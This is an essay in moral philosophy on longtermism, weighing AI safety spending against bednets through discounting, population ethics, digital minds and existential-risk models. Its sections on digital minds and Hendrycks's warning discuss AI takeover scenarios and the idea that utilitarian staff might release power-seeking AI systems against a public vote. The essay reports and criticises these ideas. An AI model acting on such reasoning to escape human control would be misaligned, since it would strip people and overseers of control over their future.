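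What the public thinks about future people is a separate question, which *Temporal Distance Reduces Ingroup Favoritism* (Schubert, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) partly answers. The researchers take it as well established that people favour those alive now over those who will live later. In the first of four studies, they asked Americans to choose between a charity for compatriots and one for whoever needed the money most, and varied when the beneficiaries would live. The further in the future the beneficiaries lived, the more often participants chose the global charity. To test whether this was only because participants expected the United States to disappear, the researchers told some participants in a second study to assume that the country would still exist 5 or 500 years from now. The effect shrank somewhat but persisted. In the third study, people's preference for their local community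 and for their own family and its descendants also weakened with distance in time. In the fourth, participants who put compatriots ahead of foreigners also tended to put present people ahead of future people.

These results give some support to the premise that voters are partial to the present. They don't show what δ a government should use, because the main studies compared groups of people living at the same time rather than present lives with future ones.

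### What experts on discounting recommend

Drupp and colleagues surveyed specialists about δ. They identified 627 potential experts, most of whom had published a relevant paper in a leading economics journal since 2000, and in 2014 asked them what values an international organisation should use for public projects with consequences over more than a century. They analysed 197 responses, 185 of which included numbers.

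The most common answer for δ was zero, and 38% of respondents gave a figure between 0 and 0.1%. The median was 0.5%, the mean 1.1% and the highest answer 8%. Drupp and colleagues conclude that they cannot confirm the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's statement that there is "a broad consensus for a zero or near-zero" rate.

On the restricted estimate, the median answer is just above the rate at which bednets overtake AI. This is weak evidence for bednets, since the AI figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Some respondents may also have included extinction risk in their answers, as Stern did, because the questionnaire offered "utility discount rate" as an alternative name for δ. Economists who publish on discounting know a lot about the effects of choosing a rate, but this gives them no special authority on whether people born later matter less.

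The respondents agreed much more about *r*. Over three-quarters of them would accept an overall rate of 2%. This agreement helps a government plan a railway, but it helps little in judging longtermism. With growth of 2%, one economist could reach an *r* of 2% with a δ of 0 and an η of 1, and another with a δ of 1% and an η of one half. Both would discount the railway's benefits at the same rate, but they would disagree by a factor of 10,000 about the AI example.

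### Partiality towards the present

Caney's argument for a zero rate assumes that caring less about some people means thinking they have a lower moral status. Mogensen denies this. He cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but he doesn't think other people should do the same. If relationships can justify extra concern, perhaps our relationship to the next few generations can justify caring more about them than about people in the distant future.

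Mogensen calls one version of this idea discounting for kinship. We may favour our children, our grandchildren a little less, and later descendants less still as the family tie weakens. Parfit had objected that special ties make no difference when we inflict grave harms. Mogensen finds this hard to believe. Many people think it permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but they would see a much stronger reason against it if the one were their own child.

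Parfit also argued that a discount for kinship has to level off, because we owe something even to complete strangers, and a remote descendant should never count for less than a stranger living today. Mogensen agrees and uses this to test proposed rates. At 1.5% a year, wellbeing in 500 years gets 1/1,710 of the weight of wellbeing today. To justify that by kinship, we would have to value one living relative as much as 1,710 living strangers, which he considers excessive clan loyalty. The rate therefore has to fall over time, which means later generations will disagree with our priorities. He thinks this is acceptable because a society consists of different people with different loyalties at different times.

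Discounting for kinship does little to help a donor in Norway choose between AI safety and bednets for Malawi, because the children who would sleep under the nets are no more related to her than most of the people who will live in the year 3000. Mogensen makes this point about climate policy. When a citizen of a rich country must choose between cutting emissions and funding development now, both groups who would benefit are often strangers to her, and kinship gives no reason to discount either group relative to the other.

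The situation may be different when humanity acts together. Mogensen imagines two mothers who can live up to their shared reasons only by cooperating to save two of three drowning people, who are a son of each mother and a stranger to both. Together they have most reason to save the two sons, although neither mother has a reason of her own to prefer the other's son to the stranger. Similarly, all living people together may have reason to favour the next generation, who are collectively their children. *The only ethical argument for positive δ?* (Mogensen, 2022), the published version of his argument, concludes that the limits of discounting for kinship largely disappear for decisions that concern the global community. An international treaty on AI might be a decision of this kind.

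In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), Samuel Scheffler proposed that each person may give their own interests and projects some multiple of the weight they would have from an impartial point of view. Suppose we extend this permission to a whole generation and let it count each of its members a hundred times as heavily as anyone who comes later. On the restricted estimate, $100 spent on AI would still be worth one life, or 40 times as much as the same sum spent on bednets. Partiality would reverse the comparison only if the multiple were extreme (above 4,000) or kept compounding, and Parfit's point about strangers is a good reason to think that it shouldn't compound forever.

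### Eigenism

In *Eigenism* (2026), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks offers a theory in which concern does keep falling. In his theory, a rational agent multiplies each being's wellbeing by how connected that being is to the agent, and tries to maximize the total. Connectedness is the share of the agent's identity (its memories, values, relationships and history) that the other being carries. An egoist gives everyone else a connectedness of zero, and a utilitarian gives everyone a connectedness of one. Hendrycks first develops the theory for AI systems, which developers can copy and merge, and then applies it to people.

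Information tends to degrade as people pass it on, so connectedness falls with time and nobody has to choose a value of δ. Hendrycks thinks we have strong duties to the world of our children and grandchildren, but that people a million years from now will be moral strangers. He answers the non-identity problem by regarding future people as continuations of a pattern that exists now, so we can have reason to care how their lives go even if our choice determines which individuals are born.

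The main difficulty is the speed of the decline in connectedness. Hendrycks relies on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory by which information about a source cannot increase as it passes along a chain. The theorem doesn't determine how fast the information must decrease, and people still use proofs that Euclid wrote more than 2,000 years ago. Connectedness also depends on more than distance in time. A child in Malawi shares few memories or projects with a donor in Oslo. If connectedness acted only as a weight, future people would have to be on average 4,000 times less connected to the donor than this child for bednets to be the better donation.

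Hendrycks can reply that, in his preferred version of the theory, people who carry the same piece of a pattern divide the credit for it. The total weight of strangers who share only ordinary human traits with us is therefore limited, even if there are a trillion of them. This would block the longtermist calculation, but the same rule applies to people alive today. Eight billion people divide the credit for our common traits, so each stranger's share is tiny and shrinks whenever another person is born. Someone who thinks that saving two million strangers is about twice as good as saving one million will find this hard to accept.

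### Do very high stakes create a duty?

Even if *w* is 1 and spending on AI does far more good than spending on bednets, it still has to be shown that anyone *ought* to choose it. Greaves and MacAskill argue that one ought to choose an option close to the best when the stakes are very high, no serious moral constraint rules it out, and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor. They claim that the most important decisions people face today meet these conditions.

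Greaves and MacAskill support the first premise with Kant's view that one may not lie even to save a friend's life. Most people reject this view because the stakes are too high for the rule against lying to matter. Similarly, people may have to give up luxuries or live apart from their families in wartime. The premise is more modest than the Stakes Principle that Mogensen criticised in *Staking Our Future*, because it leaves some permissions and prohibitions in place whatever the stakes. These might include a parent's permission to save her own child and the prohibition on torture. Greaves and MacAskill also deny that their view would justify atrocities for the sake of the distant future. They say France could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror.

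The second premise is most plausible for someone who has already decided how much to give away, since moving a $1,000 donation from one charity to another costs the donor nothing extra. It is less clear how much of their income people or societies should devote to the far future. Greaves and MacAskill reply that even if there is a limit to the sacrifice morality can require, rich societies are nowhere near it. They claim only that the stakes are very high "at least" on their main and low estimates of the future population, so a reader who accepts only the restricted estimate has less reason to accept the duty.

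In *Essays on Longtermism*, Emma Curran objects that individual future people would generally have only weak complaints if we didn't help them. In the AI example, $1 billion lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, so each future person gains at most a tiny chance of a better life. By comparison, if it costs $5 to protect a child with a bednet and $4,000 to save a life, each protected child gains a 1 in 800 chance of escaping death, which is 125 times as large. Some philosophers hold that many weak claims cannot add up to outweigh stronger ones, and on their view the number of future people doesn't settle what we owe.

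Greaves and MacAskill answer that this would excuse too much. A British man deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could expect to make only a tiny difference to any other particular person, and so can someone deciding whether to vote or to reduce their carbon emissions. Yet they think people clearly have a duty to act in at least some of these cases. They concede in a footnote that none of the examples involves giving up the chance to save many *identified* people. This concession matters a great deal for a health minister who would have to take money from patients already in hospital, but it matters less than it may seem for bednets, because a donor doesn't know which children the nets will save.

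They give a similar reply to anyone who thinks that high stakes create no duty when our choice changes who will be born. Most of the expected damage from climate change will fall on people who don't exist yet, and any serious climate policy will affect who those people are. If changing who is born cancelled our duties, governments would have little obligation to protect future people from climate change.

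This reply works against someone who denies all duties to future people, but one can also deny only some of them. Charlotte Unruh, also in *Essays on Longtermism*, argues against a moral duty to make the future go best. Someone who rejects that duty can still think it wrong to leave leaking nuclear waste for people in 3000, just as a person who must not poison her neighbours' well needn't spend her life improving their water supply. On this view, climate change looks like a poor test case, because rich countries are causing the damage they are supposed to prevent. A donor who chooses bednets over AI safety isn't causing an AI catastrophe, but a company that builds a dangerous AI system might be, so it could have a strong duty to future people even if the donor has none.

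Stefan Riedener argues in the same volume that caring as much about people in the far future as about our contemporaries would alienate us, making our lives less authentic and less meaningful. A teacher who saw her pupils mainly as a means to a better year 10,000 would have lost something important. But Greaves and MacAskill don't need her to see them this way. She could love her pupils, give 5% of her salary to AI safety, and seldom think about the distant future. Riedener's concern is more serious for someone choosing a career, since the duty Greaves and MacAskill defend covers careers too. A person who gives up teaching for AI research that she finds pointless may be making a considerable sacrifice, and their argument applies only when the sacrifice is comparatively minor.

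## Is it a loss if future people never exist?

Every calculation so far is based on the assumption that a future person who never exists is as great a loss as a death. Parfit's comparison of peace and two nuclear wars shows how much this assumption matters. With 8 billion people alive, a war that kills 99% of them kills 7.92 billion, and a war that kills everyone kills 80 million more. If only deaths count, the difference between peace and the 99% war is 99 times as large as the difference between the two wars. But if the survivors would eventually have had 10¹⁴ descendants, and the absence of each is as bad as a death, the difference between the two wars is more than 12,000 times as large as the difference between peace and the 99% war.

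Population ethics compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. On the total view, a population is better the greater its sum of wellbeing, so adding a good life is an improvement, and Parfit was right about the two wars. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. People who never exist can't be worse off, so the main difference between the two wars is the extra 80 million deaths. Critical-level views count a new life as an improvement only if its wellbeing is above some positive level, so extinction is still an enormous loss if our descendants would live well above that level.

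### Five populations

In the table below, a wellbeing of 0 means a life no better for the person than nothing, and 50 means a very good one. The same ten people exist in every population, but the extra people differ. The critical level is 10. The last column gives the simplest person-affecting score, which adds up the wellbeing of the original ten and counts extra people only if their lives are worse than nothing.

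| Population | Original ten | Extra people | Total view | Critical-level view | Simple person-affecting view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 each | none | 500 | 400 | 500 |
| B | 50 each | 10 at 40 | 900 | 700 | 500 |
| C | 50 each | 10 at 20 | 700 | 500 | 500 |
| D | 50 each | 10 at −20 | 300 | 100 | 300 |
| Z | 1 each | 990 at 1 | 1,000 | −9,000 | 10 |

On the total view, Z is the best of the five, although everyone in it has a life barely worth living. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. *Population Ethics*, an online introduction to the subject, points out that nearly everyone accepts some trade of quality for quantity. For example, our world of 8 billion people seems better than a world with one slightly happier inhabitant. It adds that believers in the total view needn't try to maximise the population, since more people won't mean more wellbeing if their lives go badly.

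Critical-level views avoid the repugnant conclusion but have another awkward implication. If the critical level is 10, adding ten people at 5 to population A lowers its score by 50, while adding one person at −20 lowers it by only 30. These views therefore imply that it would be better to create one miserable person than ten people whose lives are modestly good. The critical level is also hard to determine. John Broome, who thinks there is such a level, has said that without knowing it we can't tell whether humanity's early extinction would make the world better or worse.

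Population D illustrates what philosophers call the asymmetry. Most people think it would be wrong to have a child who was certain to suffer terribly, but few think a couple does wrong by not having a child who would be happy. Jan Narveson summed up the second half of this in a slogan, that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. The person-affecting score in the table matches the asymmetry only because it includes a special rule for miserable lives. Defenders of the asymmetry must still explain why misery counts against creating someone if joy doesn't count in favour.

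### The non-identity problem

Populations B and C present a harder problem for person-affecting views. Parfit imagined a society choosing between conserving its natural resources and depleting them. Depletion would make the quality of life slightly higher now and much lower a few centuries later, though people's lives would still be worth living. The choice would also affect who met whom and when they had children. After a few centuries, nobody alive under depletion would have existed under conservation, so depletion would have made none of them worse off.

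The extra people in C have 20 units each, but they wouldn't have had 40 in B, because B contains ten different people. So B and C get the same simple person-affecting score. Most people find this very hard to believe, since it means a policy can impoverish the whole future without making anything worse.

One response is to compare outcomes without asking whether particular individuals are better off. If ten extra people will exist whatever we do, it is better for them to be at 40 than at 20, whoever they are. We can call this a wide person-affecting view, and the stricter version a narrow one. On the wide view, B is better than C, but neither is better than A, because the fact that people would be happy still isn't a reason to create them.

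### Extinction and lasting tyranny

On either person-affecting view, preventing extinction loses almost all of its far-future value. What remains is mostly the benefit to people now alive, which on Greaves and MacAskill's AI figures is about 0.008 lives saved per $100, a third as many as bednets save. *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen 2023), a report for the Global Priorities Institute, describes another possible reason to want humanity to continue, which is that humanity is an existing thing of value that we should conserve, as we might conserve an old forest. Someone can hold this view without thinking it good to add happy people. But it isn't obvious that the value of conserving humanity grows with the number of people who would live, so it can't simply replace 10¹⁴ in the calculation.

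Preventing a lasting bad regime is different, because a large population will exist either way. Suppose that 10¹⁴ people will live after us, each with a wellbeing of 40 if things go well and 20 under a permanent dictatorship. On both the wide view and the total view, preventing the dictatorship is worth 20 units per person. Greaves and MacAskill rely on this to answer critics who doubt that adding good lives is an improvement. They argue that the case for strong longtermism can rest on raising the wellbeing of a large future population instead of enlarging it (Southan 2022, *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'*).

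On the narrow view, however, most of this value disappears too. A dictatorship that lasted for centuries would change who was born, just as depletion would, so it would harm people born long after it began only if their lives were worse than nothing. The fallback therefore requires either a wide view or a regime that terrible. This requirement is modest, since anyone who holds the narrow view must also say that ruining the climate of the year 2500 would be no worse for the people alive then.

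### Which kind of risk is AI?

Greaves and MacAskill discuss AI under the heading of non-extinction persistent states, so their largest figure would still hold on a wide person-affecting view. Yet in the takeover scenario they describe, the AI has reason to "eliminate or permanently suppress" human beings. They note that it might then settle the stars and create a vast workforce to pursue its goals, but concede that this workforce might consist almost entirely of AI systems. If no humans survive, and those systems either aren't conscious or have lives that don't matter morally, the world after the takeover is morally much like an empty one, and the scenario should be classed with extinction.

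Many people who work on AI worry about extinction. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Samuel Marks, who leads work on supervising advanced AI at Anthropic, writes that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes". His colleague Evan Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All* also describes futures in which humans survive. People might gradually hand over control until they could no longer understand or direct their own affairs, or AI systems might keep them as pets. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* lists long-lived dictatorships, like the one Greaves and MacAskill describe, among the risks.

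Nobody knows how the risk divides among these outcomes. The 5% median that Greaves and MacAskill cite from a survey of researchers covers any extremely bad long-run outcome, so it doesn't separate them. But spending on AI safety may still do more good than bednets even if nearly all AI catastrophes would end in extinction. Suppose 99 out of 100 would, and one would leave a large human population living so badly that the loss was as great. On a wide person-affecting view, the restricted estimate then falls from 100 lives per $100 to about one, which is still 40 times as good as bednets. Bednets would do more good only if fewer than 1 in 4,000 catastrophes left such a population.

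This calculation assumes that the money prevents every kind of catastrophe equally well, which is doubtful. Alignment research might stop an AI from killing everyone but do nothing about a dictator whose AI obeys him perfectly, and it could even make him more secure. Someone with a wide person-affecting view therefore has more reason to fund work on who controls AI, and can't rely only on the longtermist case for alignment. Greaves and MacAskill's claim about AI is right for dictatorships, but for AI takeover it depends on a disputed view about digital minds.

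### Does neutrality mean zero?

The simple person-affecting score treats an extra happy life as worth exactly nothing. Broome showed that neutrality about adding people can't coherently mean this. Suppose we could add ten particular people to population A at a welfare level of either 40 or 20. If adding them at either level is exactly as good as not adding them, then both additions are equally good. But adding them at 40 is better for those same ten people and worse for nobody.

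A defender of neutrality can reply that the populations with and without the extra people are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. For example, someone who can't rank life as a musician against life as a lawyer may still be unable to do so when the law firm offers another $1,000 a year.

But incomparability can let a neutral change cancel out a bad one, a problem Broome called greedy neutrality. If adding ten happy people leaves the world neither better nor worse over some range, that may remain true even if the original ten lose a little wellbeing, perhaps falling from 50 to 45. We'd expect a neutral change plus a bad change to be bad overall.

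Katie Steele applied the point to longtermism in a talk, and her chapter "Longtermism and Neutrality about More Lives", in the 2025 volume edited by Greaves and colleagues, takes up the same subject. In *Neutrality about creating good lives*, Steele (2022) grants that neutrality rules out one unwelcome longtermist maxim, that enough extra happy lives can outweigh any deterioration in present ones. But according to the abstract published by the Institute for Futures Studies (2022), she thinks neutrality allows a similar maxim, that enough extra lives can *offset* an extreme deterioration, so that the result isn't worse. She concludes that critics of longtermism do better to challenge its factual assumptions.

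Her argument shows that neutrality doesn't establish that bednets are better than preventing extinction, or that they are worse. If the two are incomparable, a donor may choose either, whereas strong longtermism requires the far-future option to be better. So neutrality blocks the strong longtermist case for preventing extinction, but it gives present people less protection than its supporters may have hoped.

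### Would a world without us be worse?

Some people go beyond neutrality and think that extinction might be an improvement. The simple person-affecting score implies this. Suppose one in a million of our 10¹⁴ descendants would have a life at −20. The happy descendants add nothing to the score, while the 100 million miserable ones subtract 2 billion units. A painless end, in which people stopped having children, could then be better than carrying on, even though all the other descendants would have been glad to be alive.

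David Benatar thinks that "it would be better, all things considered, if there were no more people". Mogensen argues that the asymmetry doesn't support this conclusion, because people who infer it misunderstand what it means to be neutral about happy lives. If a happy life is neutral only in the sense that it is incomparable with no life, we can't count it as zero when we add up the value of the future. Because this kind of neutrality is greedy, a future with happy lives and a few miserable ones may not be worse than no future, just as adding happy people earlier kept the outcome from being worse despite the losses to the original ten. Mogensen's 2025 chapter, "Would a World Without Us Be Worse?", is an abridged version of the population ethics part of his report.

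The total view doesn't guarantee that extinction would be bad either, because the sum of future wellbeing could be negative. In the last book he published in his lifetime, Parfit asked whether human history will have been worth it, and wrote only that our descendants "might" make the future very good. Mogensen notes that this falls well short of saying that they will. He also cites Paul Taylor, who suggested that other living things would greet our extinction with "Good riddance!", and Todd May, who thinks the torment we inflict on animals is a reason to take seriously the idea that our extinction would be desirable, since that torment is likely to continue and may increase.

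Uncertainty about how good the future will be reduces the value of preventing extinction but doesn't necessarily remove it. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the future is good and a 40% chance that it is equally bad. The expected value is a fifth of what it would be if the future were certainly good, so $100 that would have been worth 100 lives is now worth 20, still 800 times as much as the same money spent on bednets. If the chance of a good future is 49% and the chance of a bad one is 51%, the $100 does harm equivalent to two deaths. When the future population is large, it is very important to know whether the average life will be good, but nobody can measure that.

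One pessimistic theory holds that, whatever the average life is like, some suffering is so terrible that no amount of happiness can outweigh it. Among 10¹⁴ people, someone would almost certainly suffer that badly, so extinction can look desirable however happy everyone else is. Mogensen counts this implication against the theory. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on the weight of suffering* replies that the theory can be combined with other principles about value, so it need not favour extinction all things considered, and that extinction through voluntary childlessness might not be bad in any case. The philosopher Simon Knutsson, who takes seriously the idea that an empty world would be better, defends only peaceful conclusions, such as that people should stop having children or that humanity shouldn't spend resources on perpetuating itself.

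Mogensen still believes that extinction would be very bad, as he told Qureshi and Wiblin in an interview for 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. Even a pessimist has little reason to welcome extinction caused by AI. An engineered plague that killed every human would leave most animals alive, including any that suffer in the wild, and an AI that replaced us might fill space with minds that suffer more than we do. Pessimists and optimists can agree that it is worth improving future lives that are going to happen anyway.

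### Do digital minds count as future generations?

Digital minds account for the largest population estimates. Greaves and MacAskill's figure for a settled Milky Way rises from 10³⁶ lives to 10⁴⁵ if conscious AI systems are possible. A one-in-a-billion chance of the digital scenario therefore adds as much to the expected population as certainty of the biological one. Their restricted estimate leaves digital minds out. But for anyone who accepts the total view and gives the digital scenario a serious chance, nearly all of the future's expected value lies in that scenario.

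Greaves and MacAskill define "human" to include any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even if they aren't biological. They note that on leading theories in the philosophy of mind, consciousness doesn't have to be biological. They also think digital beings could travel between stars more easily than biological humans could and turn energy into conscious life more efficiently. But even if AI can be conscious, a particular AI system might not be, or might not enjoy its life.

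Whether such beings would be *our* descendants is a separate question. Mogensen imagines a future with no human organisms but billions of emulated minds, first made by scanning people's brains, that still have psychologies and virtual bodies like ours. Many of us would hesitate to call this extinction. He suggests the answer depends on why we want humanity to survive. Successors with alien bodies and minds may not qualify if we want to conserve something that already exists, but they might if we care more about the values that will govern the future, provided they came to differ from us through changes we could endorse.

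On the total view, a digital mind's happiness counts whether or not we regard it as a descendant, just as an animal's does. Bostrom's definition of existential risk also refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", so replacing humanity with flourishing AI systems might not count as an existential catastrophe.

### Hendrycks's warning about utilitarians

In *Suicidal Compassion* (September 2026), Hendrycks argued that this way of thinking is dangerous when people who hold it work at AI companies. If AI systems could get far more wellbeing from the same resources than humans can, a utilitarian would prefer to give those resources to AI. A utilitarian might be happy to reserve a small share for humans, such as 0.01% of all resources, because so little would be lost. But Hendrycks points out that nobody can control the outcome so precisely. People may have to choose between guaranteeing human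 survival and keeping open the chance of an enormous digital population, and he thinks utilitarians might risk human survival for that chance.

Greaves and MacAskill's population figures show how extreme the gamble could be. Suppose one policy guarantees a Milky Way full of biological humans, with 10³⁶ lives. Another gives a 99% chance of an empty universe and a 1% chance of 10⁴⁵ equally good digital lives. If we accept the total view and rank policies by expected value, the second is ten million times better.

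Hendrycks says this might matter if the public votes to keep humans in control of society and utilitarians at a company think the decision will deprive future AI systems of too much wellbeing. The utilitarians might be tempted to release AI systems that share their values and can take power. Hendrycks would like the US government to block utilitarian influence inside AI companies once AI can do more of the research itself.

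Hendrycks has little evidence that anyone would do this. He cites the Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch, who guesses that about 10% of AI professionals would be content for humanity to die out because they think AI will be morally better than we are, and that another 5% would accept extinction because they think AI will be fitter to survive. These are one person's estimates, and they cover the whole profession rather than the people who make decisions at its leading companies. Hendrycks also points to the ties between effective altruism and senior staff at several companies, especially Anthropic, but concedes that perhaps none of them would endorse human extinction. Two researchers he quotes hold views closer to the ones that worry him. One argues for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs", and the other has written that a takeover by humans might be worse than one by AI, though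 he meant rule by a single human rather than a democracy.

Some utilitarian arguments point in the direction Hendrycks fears. *The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a consistent longtermist utilitarian does not inherently prefer a future dominated by humans to one dominated by AI. Another, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, presents a preliminary case that utilitarians shouldn't care much about alignment, because AI systems with goals unlike ours could still have lives that matter. In a discussion of *P(utopia) is more important than P(doom)*, a reader objects that the post classes a future with 10 billion happy humans around every star as "mediocre".

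### The utilitarian reply

The most direct answer to Hendrycks is that a utilitarian who wants a universe of happy AI systems has to solve alignment first. A participant in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, an online discussion of his essay, writes that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue whatever goals it happened to have, which might not include anyone's wellbeing, human or digital. Another participant objects that an AI could be misaligned with us and still be very good at maximising its own wellbeing. That is possible, but a utilitarian would need some reason to expect it. A commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* thinks it matters more which AI systems would go on to create large numbers of valuable minds, and one argument in the post is that aligned systems are more likely to want to.

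Delay also loses little on the total view. In the digital Milky Way scenario, civilisation lasts 10¹¹ centuries, so waiting a century to learn whether AI systems are conscious, and whether their lives would be good, would lose roughly one part in 100 billion of the future's value. If the wait lowered the chance of a worthless future by only one in a million, the benefit would be about 100,000 times the loss. *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*, from the website accompanying Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly concludes that holding off on superintelligence for the foreseeable future is the best option both for people now alive and for the long-term future, including its non-human minds.

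These replies are convincing against anyone who wants to rush, but less so against a utilitarian who expects humans to keep AI under control forever. A century's delay would prevent almost none of the 10⁴⁵ lives, but a permanent ban on digital minds could prevent nearly all of them. Hendrycks's example of the public vote is about permanent control, and in that case the total view does conflict with what most people want.

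Hendrycks would avoid the conflict by adopting Eigenism, which makes concern depend on connection to us and so gives humans priority over distant machines. Critics think this goes too far. *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* asks whether you could really matter 360 billion times more than a foreign stranger. We can protect humanity from the gamble without adopting Eigenism. A longtermist can believe that a digital future would contain more value and still think it wrong for a company's staff to deceive the public or seize power to bring it about, just as a doctor may not kill one patient to save five. Greaves and MacAskill leave room for such prohibitions. A utilitarian who thinks that only consequences matter has to rely on the likely results of overriding a democratic vote, which gives much weaker protection when the calculation includes 10⁴⁵ lives.

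## Must a longtermist put existential risk first?

Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future people amounts to ten thousand more centuries with ten billion lives in each. Yet many longtermists doubt that humanity will get through this one. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and the median estimate at a 2008 Oxford conference was a 19% chance of human extinction by then. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that a higher risk is usually less important to reduce, though the opposite seems obvious. If the danger is high in every century, the people we save from one catastrophe will probably fall victim to another soon afterwards.

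### If the risk never falls

Thorstad begins with a simple model that he credits to Ord. Every century humanity survives has the same value, *v*. Every century also carries the same risk of extinction, *r*, and nothing of value happens after extinction. The chance of surviving *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)^*i*, so the expected value of the future is

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

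If *r* is 20%, this comes to 4*v*, or four centuries. If *r* is 0.1%, it comes to nearly a thousand.

Now suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave later risks unchanged. Our chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. If we survive, we get the value of this century plus the expected value of everything after it, which is *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, or *v*/*r*. The benefit is therefore

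*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*.

The level of risk cancels out of the calculation, so a 1% relative cut is worth a hundredth of a century's value whether the risk is 20% or 0.02%. Removing all of this century's risk is worth just one century. If we compare equal absolute reductions, a higher risk makes the reduction less valuable, which further weakens the pessimist's case. Lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth half a century when the risk is 2%, but only a twentieth of a century when it is 20%.

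Thorstad doesn't apply this model to Greaves and MacAskill's AI example, but it makes a large difference there. With ten billion lives and a constant 20% risk each century, surviving this century is worth 5 × 10¹⁰ lives instead of 10¹⁴. Spending $100 on AI then saves 0.05 lives, which is twice as good as bednets instead of 4,000 times as good. The risk works like a discount rate of about 0.22% a year, so critics of longtermism can get much of the effect of pure time preference without claiming that later people matter less.

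However, someone who thinks the total risk is 20% would hardly put the risk from AI at only 0.1%, as Greaves and MacAskill do. Suppose AI accounts for half of the total, and $1 billion removes 1% of that half. Each $100 would save five lives, 200 times as many as the same money spent on bednets. One of those five lives would be in the present century, so the far-future benefit is only four times the near-future one. Someone this pessimistic would have excellent reason to fund AI safety but only weak reason to accept strong longtermism. Thorstad concedes that some work on existential risk may be worth its cost for the sake of people alive now.

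### Could a better future make up for the risk?

Later centuries may be worth more than ours because more people live in them or because people live better. Thorstad considers a case in which value grows with the square of time, so that the tenth century from now is worth 100 times as much as the first. If the risk is 20% per century, a 1% cut in this century's risk is still worth less than half a century. He also considers actions that reduce the risk in every future century, but even a 90% cut of this kind would be worth only 45 centuries.

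Even if existential risk stays high, reducing it can be very valuable if the population grows enough and soon enough. Suppose that 5,000 years from now our descendants fill the Solar System with 10¹⁹ people per century. At a 20% risk per century, humanity has a 1 in 70,000 chance of lasting that long, yet the expected number of future people is still about 6 × 10¹⁴. A 1% cut in today's risk is worth about 140 centuries like ours. If settlement takes 10,000 years instead, it adds almost nothing to the value of that cut. Thorstad makes the same point about timing, and he doubts that people would expand so aggressively, since demographers expect the population to shrink.

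### The time of perils

Pessimists usually have a different picture in mind. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that a civilisation passes through a "time of perils" when it first gains the technology to destroy itself, and that it may be much safer if it survives. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every century after that. Anyone who gets through this century can expect about 10,000 centuries, including this one. A 1% cut in this century's risk raises the chance of survival by 0.2 percentage points, so it is worth

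0.002 × 10,000 = 20 centuries,

instead of 0.01.

The table uses Thorstad's formula to show how many centuries the same 1% cut is worth when the risk stays at 20% for longer or falls less far.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 0.2 | 2 | 20 |
| 2 centuries | 0.16 | 1.6 | 16 |
| 5 centuries | 0.09 | 0.8 | 8.2 |
| 10 centuries | 0.04 | 0.28 | 2.7 |
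| 20 centuries | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.3 |
| 50 centuries | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The case for putting existential risk first requires the danger to end soon and the later risk to be very low. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. One is in danger only for a weekend, so it makes sense for her to spend a lot on getting through it. The other is in danger all year and will almost certainly die whatever she does, so she might do better to enjoy the time she has.

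### Why might the risk fall?

Pessimists think the risk is high because technology has become so powerful. Future technology will presumably be even more powerful, so they need a reason to expect the risk to fall by a factor of 2,000.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord thinks humanity as a whole could acquire virtues such as patience and unity even if individuals don't change much. Thorstad replies that neither explains how this would reduce the risk by so much. Greater unity might make governments count deaths abroad as well as at home, but several countries contain at least 5% of the world's population. Even if such a country came to care about everyone, it would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction. He also expects voters to reject a government much more patient than they are.

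Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Pollution may follow this pattern, rising as a country industrialises and falling once it can afford to clean up. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments that risk will fall, but he points out that Aschenbrenner treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most pessimists worry about technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system for pushing asteroids away from the Earth could push one towards it. Countries may also underspend on safety, because each would prefer the others to pay. Greaves and Tarsney add that faster growth could make things worse if it brought advanced AI before the governments and companies in charge had acquired better values.

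Another hope is that people on other planets would survive a disaster on Earth. Settling other planets would help with supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the risk from natural causes this century at only about 1 in 10,000, out of a total of one in six. Thorstad thinks a superintelligence able to take over the Earth could probably reach Mars too. Settlements many light years apart would be safer, but they probably won't exist for thousands of years.

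The remaining argument is that AI could end the danger. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described a future in which a single agent is powerful enough to manage existential risks. If well aligned, such a system might detect and stop every attempt to engineer a plague. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad mentions this argument in a footnote but doesn't answer it, because he thinks it depends on too many difficult questions about AI. This leaves a large gap in his case, because many longtermists expect such systems this century, which would make the dangerous period short enough for the top row of the table.

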